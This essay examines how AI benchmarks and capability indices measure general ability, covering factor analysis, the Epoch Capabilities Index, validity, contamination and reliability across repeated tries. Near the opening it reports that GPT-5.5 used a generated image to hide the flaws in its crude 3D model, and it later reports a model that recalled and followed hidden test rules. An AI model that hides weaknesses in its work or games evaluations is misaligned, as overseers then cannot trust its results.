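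Human graders are an alternative, but they are slow and expensive. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge on the freelance projects, it gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, almost three times the rate from human graders. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an attractive picture from an image generator to hide the flaws in its crude 3D model of a bathroom. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to catch this, and AI systems are still weak at using 3D software. The AI judge did rank the AI models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them.

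Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a similar gap inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data on its own research work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark horizons are estimates, not METR's measurements, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But METR's own warnings would lead one to expect a gap in this direction.

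### Economic value and generality

Suppose a town has ten occupations, and programmers earn 55% of all wages while the other nine occupations earn 5% each. A system that can only program would meet OpenAI's definition, because it can do most of the town's economically valuable work. A system that can do the other nine jobs but can't program is clearly more general, yet it falls short of the definition because those jobs make up only 45% of that work. If programmers' wages then fell by half, only the second system would meet the definition, even though neither system had changed.

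The choice of fields in GDPx has the same effect. A model could become far better at assessing insurance claims without raising its score. GDPval uses wages to choose its occupations, but it averages 30 tasks for each, so a nurse's work can count for as much as a lawyer's in the total score. That makes it a better test of breadth than its name suggests, at least for desk work.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence, from more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI performance on over 6,000 tasks in a US government catalogue of occupations. AI had mostly improved gradually across many tasks at once, with few sudden jumps in narrow areas. This supports the view that models are becoming more capable over a wide range of work, though the study included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt. It also measured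 skill rather than learning, so it can't show how a model would cope with a job it hadn't been trained for.

A defender of these tests can reply that most people who use the term AGI care about real work. An employer wants to know whether a system can do the accounts, and has little use for a separate generality score. Mollick (2026) takes roughly this approach in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defining AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He admits that this leaves out the physical world, dealing with people, and most actual jobs, where using a computer is only one task among many. Even by this definition, he finds Fable 5.2 only "almost" AGI, because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

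The reply is convincing for an employer who knows what work needs doing, but less so for anyone predicting how a system will handle work that no benchmark covers, which is where generality matters most. It also raises the standard for the tests, because a job is more than a series of separate commissions. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the RLI and a third benchmark, and expect systems with higher scores to be more useful. But they argue that even a high score would not show that AI could take over a whole profession, because the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. In November 2026 their colleague Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard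 it expects of an employee.

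## Do scores on different benchmarks reflect one general ability?

Epoch AI's capabilities index gives each model a single number based on its scores across dozens of benchmarks. One number is a fair summary only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest. They do, and this pattern is more consistent than the similar one in people's scores on mental tests. This could mean that models have something like general intelligence, or that companies with more to spend on training improve their models at everything.

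### The general factor in people

Suppose five people take three tests, with a maximum of 10 marks on each.

| Person | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Shape puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Ben | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Carla | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Dev | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Eve | 4 | 5 | 5 |

People who score well on one test usually score well on the others. Correlation measures this on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no link. Vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.8 here, and shape puzzles correlate at 0.6 with each.

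Factor analysis, the method behind Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could account for such correlations. Principal component analysis, a simpler related method, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between people. In this table, the best sum weights the three tests almost equally and captures 78% of the variation. One number per person therefore keeps most of the information, but it doesn't show that Carla is the best at shape puzzles.

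People's scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024). The general factor, g, accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates two claims about g. It is well established that scores on different tests rise and fall together, but psychologists still dispute whether a single mental capacity causes this. Godfrey Thomson objected in 1916 that overlap between the tests could produce the correlations, and Dhar and colleagues now make the same objection about AI.

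### The general factor in language models

Researchers have repeated this analysis with language models. In an early study, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models' scores on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

Ilić and Gignac used far more models. In March 2024 they downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a public repository, and removed near-copies, which left 591. Their 12 tests covered subjects such as school mathematics, history, health and common sense. All the tests correlated positively with one another, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation.

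The tests were narrower than those in a full human battery, which probably inflated the correlations between them. None involved spatial puzzles or measured reasoning about unfamiliar problems well. But even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate with one another at only 0.55 to 0.60. Test length is another factor, since half of the AI tests had more than 500 questions, and longer tests give more consistent scores, which correlate more strongly. The six shortest AI tests still correlated at 0.63 on average.

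More recent studies also find a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one that accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a wider set of benchmarks and found that the largest component captured about half of the variation. These shares aren't directly comparable, partly because the number of benchmarks differs. Even if five benchmarks were completely unrelated, the largest component would capture at least 20% of the variation, but with 40 benchmarks that minimum is 2.5%.

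Progress over time could explain much of this pattern, since a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost anything. Krakauer tested this on 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks. The first component captured 90% of the variation in scores. After Krakauer subtracted the part of each score predicted by the model's release date, the first component still captured 77% of the remaining variation. So the factor reflects more than progress over time, though 19 models is a small sample.

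Krakauer also argues that the factor is weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer concedes that four models are too few to confirm a change. The paper links the change to models using tools for some of their reasoning, but its analysis did not compare models with and without tools.

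Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is weaker. After the general factor is removed, scores on the five benchmarks correlate negatively, at −0.24 on average. But removing a factor that weights five tests equally leaves each model with remaining scores that add up to zero, so a high score on one test means lower scores on others. This alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, whether or not the models have specialised.

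### Item response theory

Correlations do not show how hard each test is. Item response theory estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together, from the record of who answered what correctly. In its simplest form, the chance that a test-taker answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

where θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty on the same scale, and e is about 2.718. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If a model's ability is 2 and the question's difficulty is 1, the chance is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. On a question of difficulty 3, it falls to 27%.

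Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance, so a computer searches for the values that best fit all the results. A question counts as hard if even able test-takers often miss it. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR's time horizon applies the same theory, with difficulty measured by how long humans take.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies a similar model to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write it as

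score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ (sigma) is the same S-shaped curve as before, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The formula can compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose α is 2 for two benchmarks, one easy and one hard.

| Model | Easy benchmark (D = 0) | Hard benchmark (D = 1) | Capability C |
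|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | Not tested; predicted 12% | 0 |
| Y | 88% | 50% | 1 |
| Z | Not tested; predicted 98% | 88% | 2 |

Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if a third model has been tested on one benchmark used for each. The third model's two scores show how much harder one benchmark is than the other, which puts the first two models on one scale. Ho and colleagues linked 179 models and 38 benchmarks in this way, although they had scores for fewer than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

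By June 2026, Epoch AI was using 41 benchmarks to calculate its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores other models relative to those two. The record in November 2026 was 174, for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Although the numbers look like IQs, they compare models only with each other, not with people.

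Epoch AI calculates all the scores together, so adding results for other models can change a model's score. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) introduced a new version of the method with better estimates of uncertainty. The title of a post by Tim H (2026) describes a weakness in this version: *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The S-shaped curve reaches 100% only at infinite capability, so the calculation has to clip a perfect score to slightly below 100%. If α is 1, clipping to 99% puts the model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while clipping to 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above.

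A single overall score also hides differences between models in specific areas. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an overall ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method, a weighted average with weights it chooses itself. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the nine parts of version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index.

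| Category (25% each) | Benchmark | Weight | Tools allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase: office projects that produce files | 15% | Yes |
| | AutomationBench-AA: automating business software | 5% | Yes |
| | GDP.pdf: questions about long documents | 5% | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0: changes to open-source software | 15% | Yes |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0: jobs done by typed commands | 10% | Yes |
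| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science: scientific jobs of the same kind | 15% | Yes |
| | CritPt v2: hard research problems in physics | 10% | Yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience: recalling facts (10%), not inventing them (5%) | 15% | No |
| | HLE-Diamond: very hard exam questions | 10% | No |

Benchmarks that allow tools make up 70% of the index. Artificial Analysis now classes many older tests as "legacy", including the multiple-choice exams MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond and the mathematics contest AIME 2025. An index built from those tests would mostly measure how well a model answers exam questions, while the current one, still described as measuring "intelligence", mostly measures how well a model finishes jobs with tools.

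Changing the weights in an index can reverse a ranking. Suppose model P scores 90 on exams and 40 on tasks with tools, while model Q scores 70 and 60. If exams count for 70% of the index and tool tasks for 30%, P leads 75 to 67. If those weights are swapped, Q leads 63 to 55. The index also leaves out images, speech and languages other than English, so a model's score would not fall if it could not process images.

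The ECI still depends on such choices, because people decide which benchmarks go into it. Ho and colleagues admit that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. The choice of benchmarks may not matter much for broad comparisons. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found a correlation of 0.95 between the ECI and a measure built from different benchmarks, across 118 model versions. But those versions ranged from weak to strong, and even with a correlation that high, the two measures can rank models of similar ability differently.

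### From a common factor to general intelligence

Hospitals that are good at heart surgery are often good at cancer care too, because a large budget pays for good staff and equipment in every department. A hospital's heart surgery results therefore support a fair guess about its cancer care, but hiring a better heart surgeon would not improve that care.

Epoch AI draws a similar distinction for models. If the factor is "deep", one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and improving it improves performance on all of them. If it is "contingent", developers work on each skill separately, and the scores rise together because customers want all the skills at once.

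Both kinds of factor would produce very similar benchmark scores. Epoch AI sees weak evidence for the contingent view in its second component, which it calls "Claudiness". Models that rank high on it are good at working as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics, and the top five are all Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the benefit did not fully spread to other skills. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also supports this view, since they would need less of this data if improving one skill improved them all.

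Scale is another shared cause of scores on different benchmarks. In Ilić and Gignac's data, a model's parameter count correlated at 0.54 with its general factor score. This fits either view, because a larger network might reason better or just retain more of its training data.

Ilić and Gignac ask whether the factor is a sign of general intelligence or of achievement, meaning knowledge and skill acquired through training, and they leave the question open. They cite a challenge that the psychologist Douglas Detterman set in 2011, after IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Experts would write new intelligence tests, and the machine would have to take them using only what its programmers had given it beforehand. Ilić and Gignac say language models have arguably met this challenge to some extent, since developers are not supposed to train them on the benchmarks. But they add that AI systems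 often fail to apply what they have learned to new cases.

The larger problem is that factor analysis describes differences between models and can miss what they have in common. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. If every model in a study scored zero on that test, the scores would not vary, so the test could not affect the factor. The models could therefore all have a serious gap and still produce a very strong general factor. The generality metric avoids this problem because it is based on the successes and failures of one system at a time.

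The ADeLe Team, researchers who prefer a different method, make the same point about abilities that nearly all models have or lack. They also think models' performance is too uneven to be explained by only one to three underlying abilities. But if every model is strong at coding and weak at vision, each has an uneven profile, and a single factor can still account for most of the differences between them.

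Gignac and Eva Szodorai have proposed defining AGI as this pattern of positive correlations instead of a level of ability. Under that definition, a group of weak models could show AGI as long as the stronger ones were better at every task. The definition gives the term a precise statistical meaning, but it can't be used to determine whether any system has abilities as broad as a person's.

### Predicting results on new tests

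The factor, whatever its cause, can help predict scores on tests that weren't used to calculate it. Ho and colleagues used capability scores to predict METR's time horizons. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation, compared with 62% for a typical single benchmark.

The relationship has held up fairly well since. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five ECI points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. GPT-6 Astra is 16 points above GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, which implies a horizon of about 21 hours for GPT-6 Astra. METR estimated about a working week, which is within a factor of two of that figure even though METR had changed its tasks.

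Predictions are less reliable for unusual tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have ECI scores of 162, 166 and 174, and they rank in the same order on ARC-AGI-3, with scores of 7.78%, 62.7% and 81.2%. But an S-shaped curve fitted to the first two models' results would predict a score above 99% for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, because there are only three models and their ECI scores are themselves estimates, but it suggests that a single measure of ability can rank models correctly and still be a poor guide to the size of the gaps between them.

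*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) uses 18 scales instead of one. Each scale rates how much a question demands of one ability or area of knowledge, or how difficult it is for some other reason, such as its length. The levels run from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. In an example from the 2025 preprint, Sally looks for her marble where she left it because she did not see Anne move it. Predicting where she will look may be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for working with quantities.

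GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, after tests on a sample showed that its ratings agreed well with five people's. Fifteen models then answered the questions. A model's ability on each scale is roughly the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, so its profile doesn't depend on which other models were tested.

These profiles can explain results that a single score cannot. One small reasoning model from DeepSeek had abilities above 4 in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with low demands, but 13.3% on olympiad problems with demands of around 4 or 5. It also scored lower on GPQA than on an easier olympiad set. GPQA required less reasoning than that set, but also scientific knowledge that the model lacked.

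Zhou and colleagues also trained a program to predict from these ratings whether a model would answer a given question correctly. When comparing a question the model got right with one it got wrong, the program gave the first a higher chance of success 84% of the time for new questions from familiar tasks, 81% for unfamiliar tasks and 75% for unfamiliar benchmarks. Guessing would achieve 50%. A model's average score can't distinguish between the two questions, because it gives every question the same chance. Ordinary item response theory can't do so for new questions either, because it estimates a question's difficulty from test-takers' answers to that question.

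This is good evidence that a profile is more useful than a total for deciding whether to trust a model with a particular task. It doesn't show that 18 scales predict whole-benchmark scores better than the ECI, because Zhou and colleagues didn't compare the two. The most capable model they tested was OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and the battery had very few good questions at level 5 or above, where models from late 2026 would differ most.

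## When does a benchmark score fail to support the claim made from it?

A method that predicts benchmark scores is only as good as the benchmarks. A company might truthfully report that its model scored 91% on a set of school mathematics problems, then conclude that the model can reason, or that it could do a bookkeeper's job. The score supports the claim about reasoning only if the problems test reasoning and the model had not already seen them. The claim about bookkeeping also depends on how often the model gets the same simple task wrong.

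### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Nobody can observe an ability such as reasoning directly, so researchers need several kinds of evidence that a test measures it. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) sorts this evidence into content, criterion, convergent and discriminant validity.

GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, shows how they differ. A made-up problem in its style is "A baker sells 8 boxes of 12 rolls on Monday and half as many boxes on Tuesday. How many rolls does the baker sell over the two days?" The answer is 144.

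Content validity is how fully a benchmark's questions cover the ability named in the claim. GSM8K consists of word problems that need basic arithmetic, so its content validity is good for a claim about school word problems. It is poor for a claim about mathematics, because the benchmark has no proofs or calculus, and even poorer for a claim about reasoning in general.

Criterion validity is how well scores match some outcome outside the test. A researcher could give GSM8K to 30 models and then have each prepare real invoices. If the models with higher scores made fewer invoicing mistakes, the benchmark would have criterion validity for that task, though perhaps not for planning a delivery route.

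Convergent validity means that a test's scores agree with scores on tests of related abilities, and discriminant validity means that they don't agree too closely with scores on tests of unrelated ones. Discriminant validity is hard to show for language models because their scores rise and fall together even across unrelated subjects. If the models that are best at school mathematics are also best at history, a high mathematics score may reflect a large, well-trained model more than skill with numbers. A word problem also tests reading, and a model that reasons correctly can still lose the mark by multiplying 12 by 12 wrongly.

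### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how well researchers make this case in practice. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, most of them from 2018 to 2024, for new benchmarks of language models. They narrowed these to 2,189 by keyword and then to 522 with a language model, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445. Each paper had one reviewer, who answered a fixed list of questions about what the benchmark measured, its tasks, its scoring and the claims made from it.

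About 22% of the papers didn't define what they were measuring. Among those that did, 48% used a contested definition. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12% took all their items from data that was easy to get. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. On a 100-question test, two equally good models can easily score four or five points apart by chance, so many published rankings may mean little. Just over half the papers gave evidence that their benchmark was valid.

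Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and show how GSM8K measures up to them.

| Recommendation | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | Clear, but reading and reasoning share one score |
| Measure only that | Slips in arithmetic also cost marks |
| Choose representative items | Varied problems that people checked, but no reworded versions |
| Admit the limits of reused material | Does not apply, because the problems were new |
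| Prepare for contamination | No private items |
| Compare models statistically | Repeated runs, with the spread reported |
| Analyse the errors | Not done |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | Compared with other mathematics sets, but not linked to reasoning in general |

They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for claims about school mathematics, but that claims are less well supported when people extend them from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". A benchmark can therefore support one claim but not another.

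The review's percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, including many that now appear in product announcements. A paper that doesn't justify its benchmark's validity may still describe a good test, though readers have no way of knowing. Branford and Kraft (2026) therefore go too far in *The Benchmark Trap* when they cite the review and argue that the lack of validity, or of evidence for it, makes many benchmarks "largely useless".

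### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated when a model's training data contains test items or close copies of them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a simple way to detect contamination in base models, which have learned only to continue text. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models wrote the next questions in the test, with the answers, though none of this was in the input, and one copied a misspelling, "examble", from the original.

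The worst case was Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, which had the highest average of four models over 20 benchmarks, 85.2%. The researchers then marked every leaked item wrong, even if the model had answered correctly. ERNIE's average fell to 68.6%, the lowest of the four, and its GSM8K score fell from 91% to 17%.

That fall overstates how much of the model's score came from memorization. About 80% of the GSM8K items had leaked, so the model could still score at most about 20%. The last column below, calculated from the published figures, gives the share of items with no detected leak that the model answered correctly.

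| Benchmark | Items leaked | Original score | Score with leaked items marked wrong | Right on the remaining items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | About 86% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | About 97% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | About 100% |

On GSM8K, ERNIE got about 92% of the leaked items right and 86% of the rest, a gap of six points rather than 74. Some of those other items may also have leaked, because the method counts only exact copies and a model can remember an item without reciting it. ERNIE's fall from first to last mainly shows that its training data contained more of the tests, and its ability at mathematics remains unknown.

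New questions are a better way to check whether models have already seen a benchmark's items. Another team wrote GSM1k, a private counterpart to GSM8K, and several families of models did up to 13% worse on it, according to *NitiBench+* (2026). *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports similar evidence for newer systems. It hid parts of test items that nobody could work out from the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all guessed the missing parts correctly far more often for existing benchmarks than for newly written items.

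Contamination can happen without bad faith, because test questions turn up on web pages that quote them and in practice data that other models have generated. The developers of *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, searched their training data for runs of eight matching tokens (words or parts of words) and deleted documents that closely matched a benchmark item. They acknowledge that this misses paraphrased or translated items. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that online discussions and fragments of solutions can point a model to the answer even when no exact copy remains.

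### Training towards the test

A developer can also raise a score without using any test items, by training on thousands of similar ones. Chollet and colleagues suspected something like this on ARC-AGI. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looked for this by running two models on 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE, then on versions with small changes to the requirements or the starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

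A drop of that size suggests that part of the original score came from familiarity with the tasks, but the changes may have made the tasks harder. Telling these explanations apart would require testing skilled programmers, or a model that hadn't trained for such tasks, on both versions.

There is more direct evidence that Kimi K3.1 Pro had been exposed to the tests themselves. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, part of the Artificial Analysis index, is to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. Hidden tests check that each voice stays within a certain range, but the instructions don't give the ranges. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it included all four ranges. A model with broad knowledge might know the usual ranges for singers, which weakens this example. But an automatic judge found that the model stated hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared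 with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. An earlier audit also found that K3.1 kept following a hidden rule after testers had edited the task to contradict it, which is hard to explain as good guessing.

### Wrong answer keys

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. In 16 of them, the official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. A flawless physicist would therefore have scored about 84% on those 99 questions, and a model that scored 90% would have had to match some of the faulty answers. The 99 questions weren't a random sample, so the error rate may differ elsewhere in the exam.

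Programs that mark answers can be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 27.6% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found growing contamination, and the two faults make each other worse. If a test accepts only one of several correct programs, a model that has seen the official solution will beat one that solves the problem correctly in its own way.

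Some marking rules are too lenient. Caban reports that on the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time. Caban also describes a rule that marks answers about the capital of France only by looking for the word "Paris". It would accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time, so checking whether it marks consistently would not reveal the fault.

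### Selective reporting

Even a clean test with a correct answer key can mislead if a company chooses which results to publish. *NitiBench+* cites an audit of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which answers people prefer. The audit found that companies tested dozens of private versions of a model and published the best result.

Reporting only the best of several scores can inflate the result through luck alone. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a model on the same 500 questions, and each version would get 70% right in the long run. Individual scores will typically vary by about two points either way. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 74% on average. Customers would see only that score, although the winner would most likely drop back to 70% on 500 new questions.

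Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the team behind Llama 4, released in 2025, "used different models for different benchmarks". Each score could be accurate, but together they would give a false picture of breadth because no single model achieved them all. Branford and Kraft also criticise OpenAI for funding the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and not disclosing this until it announced its o3 model's results. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. This is a good reason to retest o3 independently, but it doesn't show that the original score was wrong.

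### Peak and dependable performance

A system's peak performance is what it can do at least once in several tries, and its dependable performance is what it does every time. The peak is the right measure for some claims. If a system writes 50 proofs and a computer rejects the 49 bad ones, the user still has a proof. The peak is the wrong measure for an assistant that pays invoices, because no such check catches its bad payments.

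*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, measures both. Its 544 questions are easy for people. One example is counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original question and three close variants. To be consistently right on a group, a model must try each question four times and get all 16 answers right. Models get no tools. The table lists the five best models and two of Anthropic's.

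| Model | Right on a single try | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models average 86% in the last column. All five got at least one answer right in every group, so Kelly and colleagues conclude that the models rarely lack the ability but often fail to use it. The detailed figures for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, suggest something slightly different. It answered 97.9% of the questions correctly at least once in four tries and 97.5% correctly on all four. Its failures were mostly on questions it got wrong every time, so asking again wouldn't have helped. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model always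 missed and half from answers that varied between tries.

About 73% of the wrong answers were perceptual mistakes, such as miscounting overlapping objects. People found the perception questions easiest and did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. This matters for generality because success on a hard task is no reason to trust a system with easier ones if it is most likely to fail the tasks that look easiest to the user.

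The results don't show that people are more reliable than the models. Four people tried each original question, working alone with pen and paper, and Google kept only questions that at least three of them got right. Even on those, people were right 91% of the time, which is below the best models' single-try scores. Nobody tested people on the variants or asked them the same question four times. Google also included only questions that at least one of several earlier models got wrong, so a 3% error rate here doesn't mean the same rate in ordinary use.

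### Errors over many steps

Small error rates matter more when a job has many steps. If a 20-step job requires every step to succeed and the steps are independent, an agent that gets each step right 97% of the time has about a 54% chance of finishing the job (0.97²⁰). At 99% per step, the chance is about 82%. To finish 90% of such jobs, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

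Steps are often not independent, meaning that success at one step changes the chance of success at the next. Suppose an agent can't read the file format used in 3% of its 20-step jobs, so it fails every step of those jobs and none of the others. It gets 97% of steps right and finishes 97% of jobs, whereas it would finish only 54% if the steps were independent. Agents can also notice and correct mistakes. If the steps are independent but the agent corrects half its mistakes, its effective success rate rises to 98.5% per step and it finishes 74% of jobs.

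The formula can also overestimate how many jobs the agent finishes. If 19 steps never fail and the twentieth succeeds 40% of the time, the average is again 97%, but the agent finishes only 40% of jobs. An early mistake that goes unnoticed can also ruin every later step.

*Humanity's First Exam* gives a rough idea of how much errors cluster in practice. The top five models averaged about 97% on a single try, so if their errors were independent, they would be right 16 times in a row only 60% of the time. The measured figure was 86%, because the errors fell repeatedly on the same questions. Since the questions were separate rather than steps of one job, the comparison does not show how a mistake in one step affects later steps.

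Caban applies the same multiplication to agent evaluations. An evaluation may lose validity because its tasks are unrepresentative, because the simulated customers don't behave like real ones, or because the judging is poor. If these three faults reduce validity by 30%, 20% and 25%, 42% of it remains (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42).

Independence is doubtful here too. Caban notes that if one company's models write the tasks, play the customers and judge the results, their shared biases can push the true figure below 42%. But if the unrepresentative tasks are also the ones with bad customers and bad judging, the faults together spoil 30% of the tasks and leave 70%, so the product is not the upper limit Caban takes it for. The three quantities are also different kinds of statistic, and Caban calls the formula a conceptual model, not a theorem. None of the well-known benchmarks Caban examined had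 a usable figure for judging, so nobody can yet calculate the overall figure for a real benchmark.

Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluation, and 26 of them did not report a chance-corrected measure of agreement between judges.

### Inferences that fail when chained

A claim about general ability usually rests on a chain of inferences: the model did well on the test, so it has the ability, so it will do the task, so it will be useful in a particular workplace. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* argues that the conclusion can be unsupported even when each inference is sound. The paper uses "projectibility" to mean whether a result extends from observed cases to unobserved ones. Projectibility is specific to each inference, so a benchmark may be a good guide to more questions of the same type but a poor guide to anything else.

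In one of its examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it has the relevant documents, and lawyers who check a research tool's work catch 99% of invented citations. These figures do not show that the tool's memos will be sound once a lawyer has checked them. The first study gave the model its documents, so it did not test the tool's search, and the second counted only invented citations. If the search misses an important case one time in five, a fifth of the memos will still be defective after the check, even though both figures are correct.

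A seller of legal research software advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" on the grounds that its product drew on a trusted database. When researchers tested tools of this kind from two leading companies, each tool gave false information on more than 17% of queries.

A chain can also fail when both studies cover the same systems and work. Suppose systems A and B each write 100 memos, and lawyers check them all.

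| | Defective drafts | Defects that lawyers catch | Defects left |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A (lower benchmark score) | 45 | 44 | 1 |
| System B (higher benchmark score) | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both | 50 | 45 | 5 |

System B scores higher on the benchmark than system A and produces fewer defective drafts, but A's drafts are safer after lawyers review them. A makes crude errors that any lawyer would spot, while B's rare errors are omissions that nothing in the draft points to. Lawyers catch 90% of defects overall, but applying that rate to each system gives the wrong prediction that A will have 4.5 defects left and B 0.5.

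The law firm can avoid the problem by checking a sample of its own finished memos. If they are good enough, it doesn't need to know whether the model has "legal reasoning ability". Someone who claims that a system is generally intelligent can't avoid the problem this way, because the claim covers work that nobody has sampled.

### Do imperfect benchmarks still rank systems?

A defender of benchmarks can accept most of these criticisms and reply that people mainly use scores to compare systems. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy still shows which of two people weighs more. Caban agrees that evaluations of agents "provide directional signal".

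There is good evidence that model rankings can stay stable when the questions or the scoring method change. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) analysed public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two underlying factors captured most of the pattern. Its predictions of missing scores were accurate enough to preserve most of the rankings that mattered. *NitiBench+*, a Thai legal benchmark, ranked 13 models almost identically on two separate sets of questions. On *Humanity's First Exam*, 18 models rank in nearly the same order whether they are scored on single tries or on a much stricter measure based on 16 tries. Only two pairs of neighbouring models swap places.

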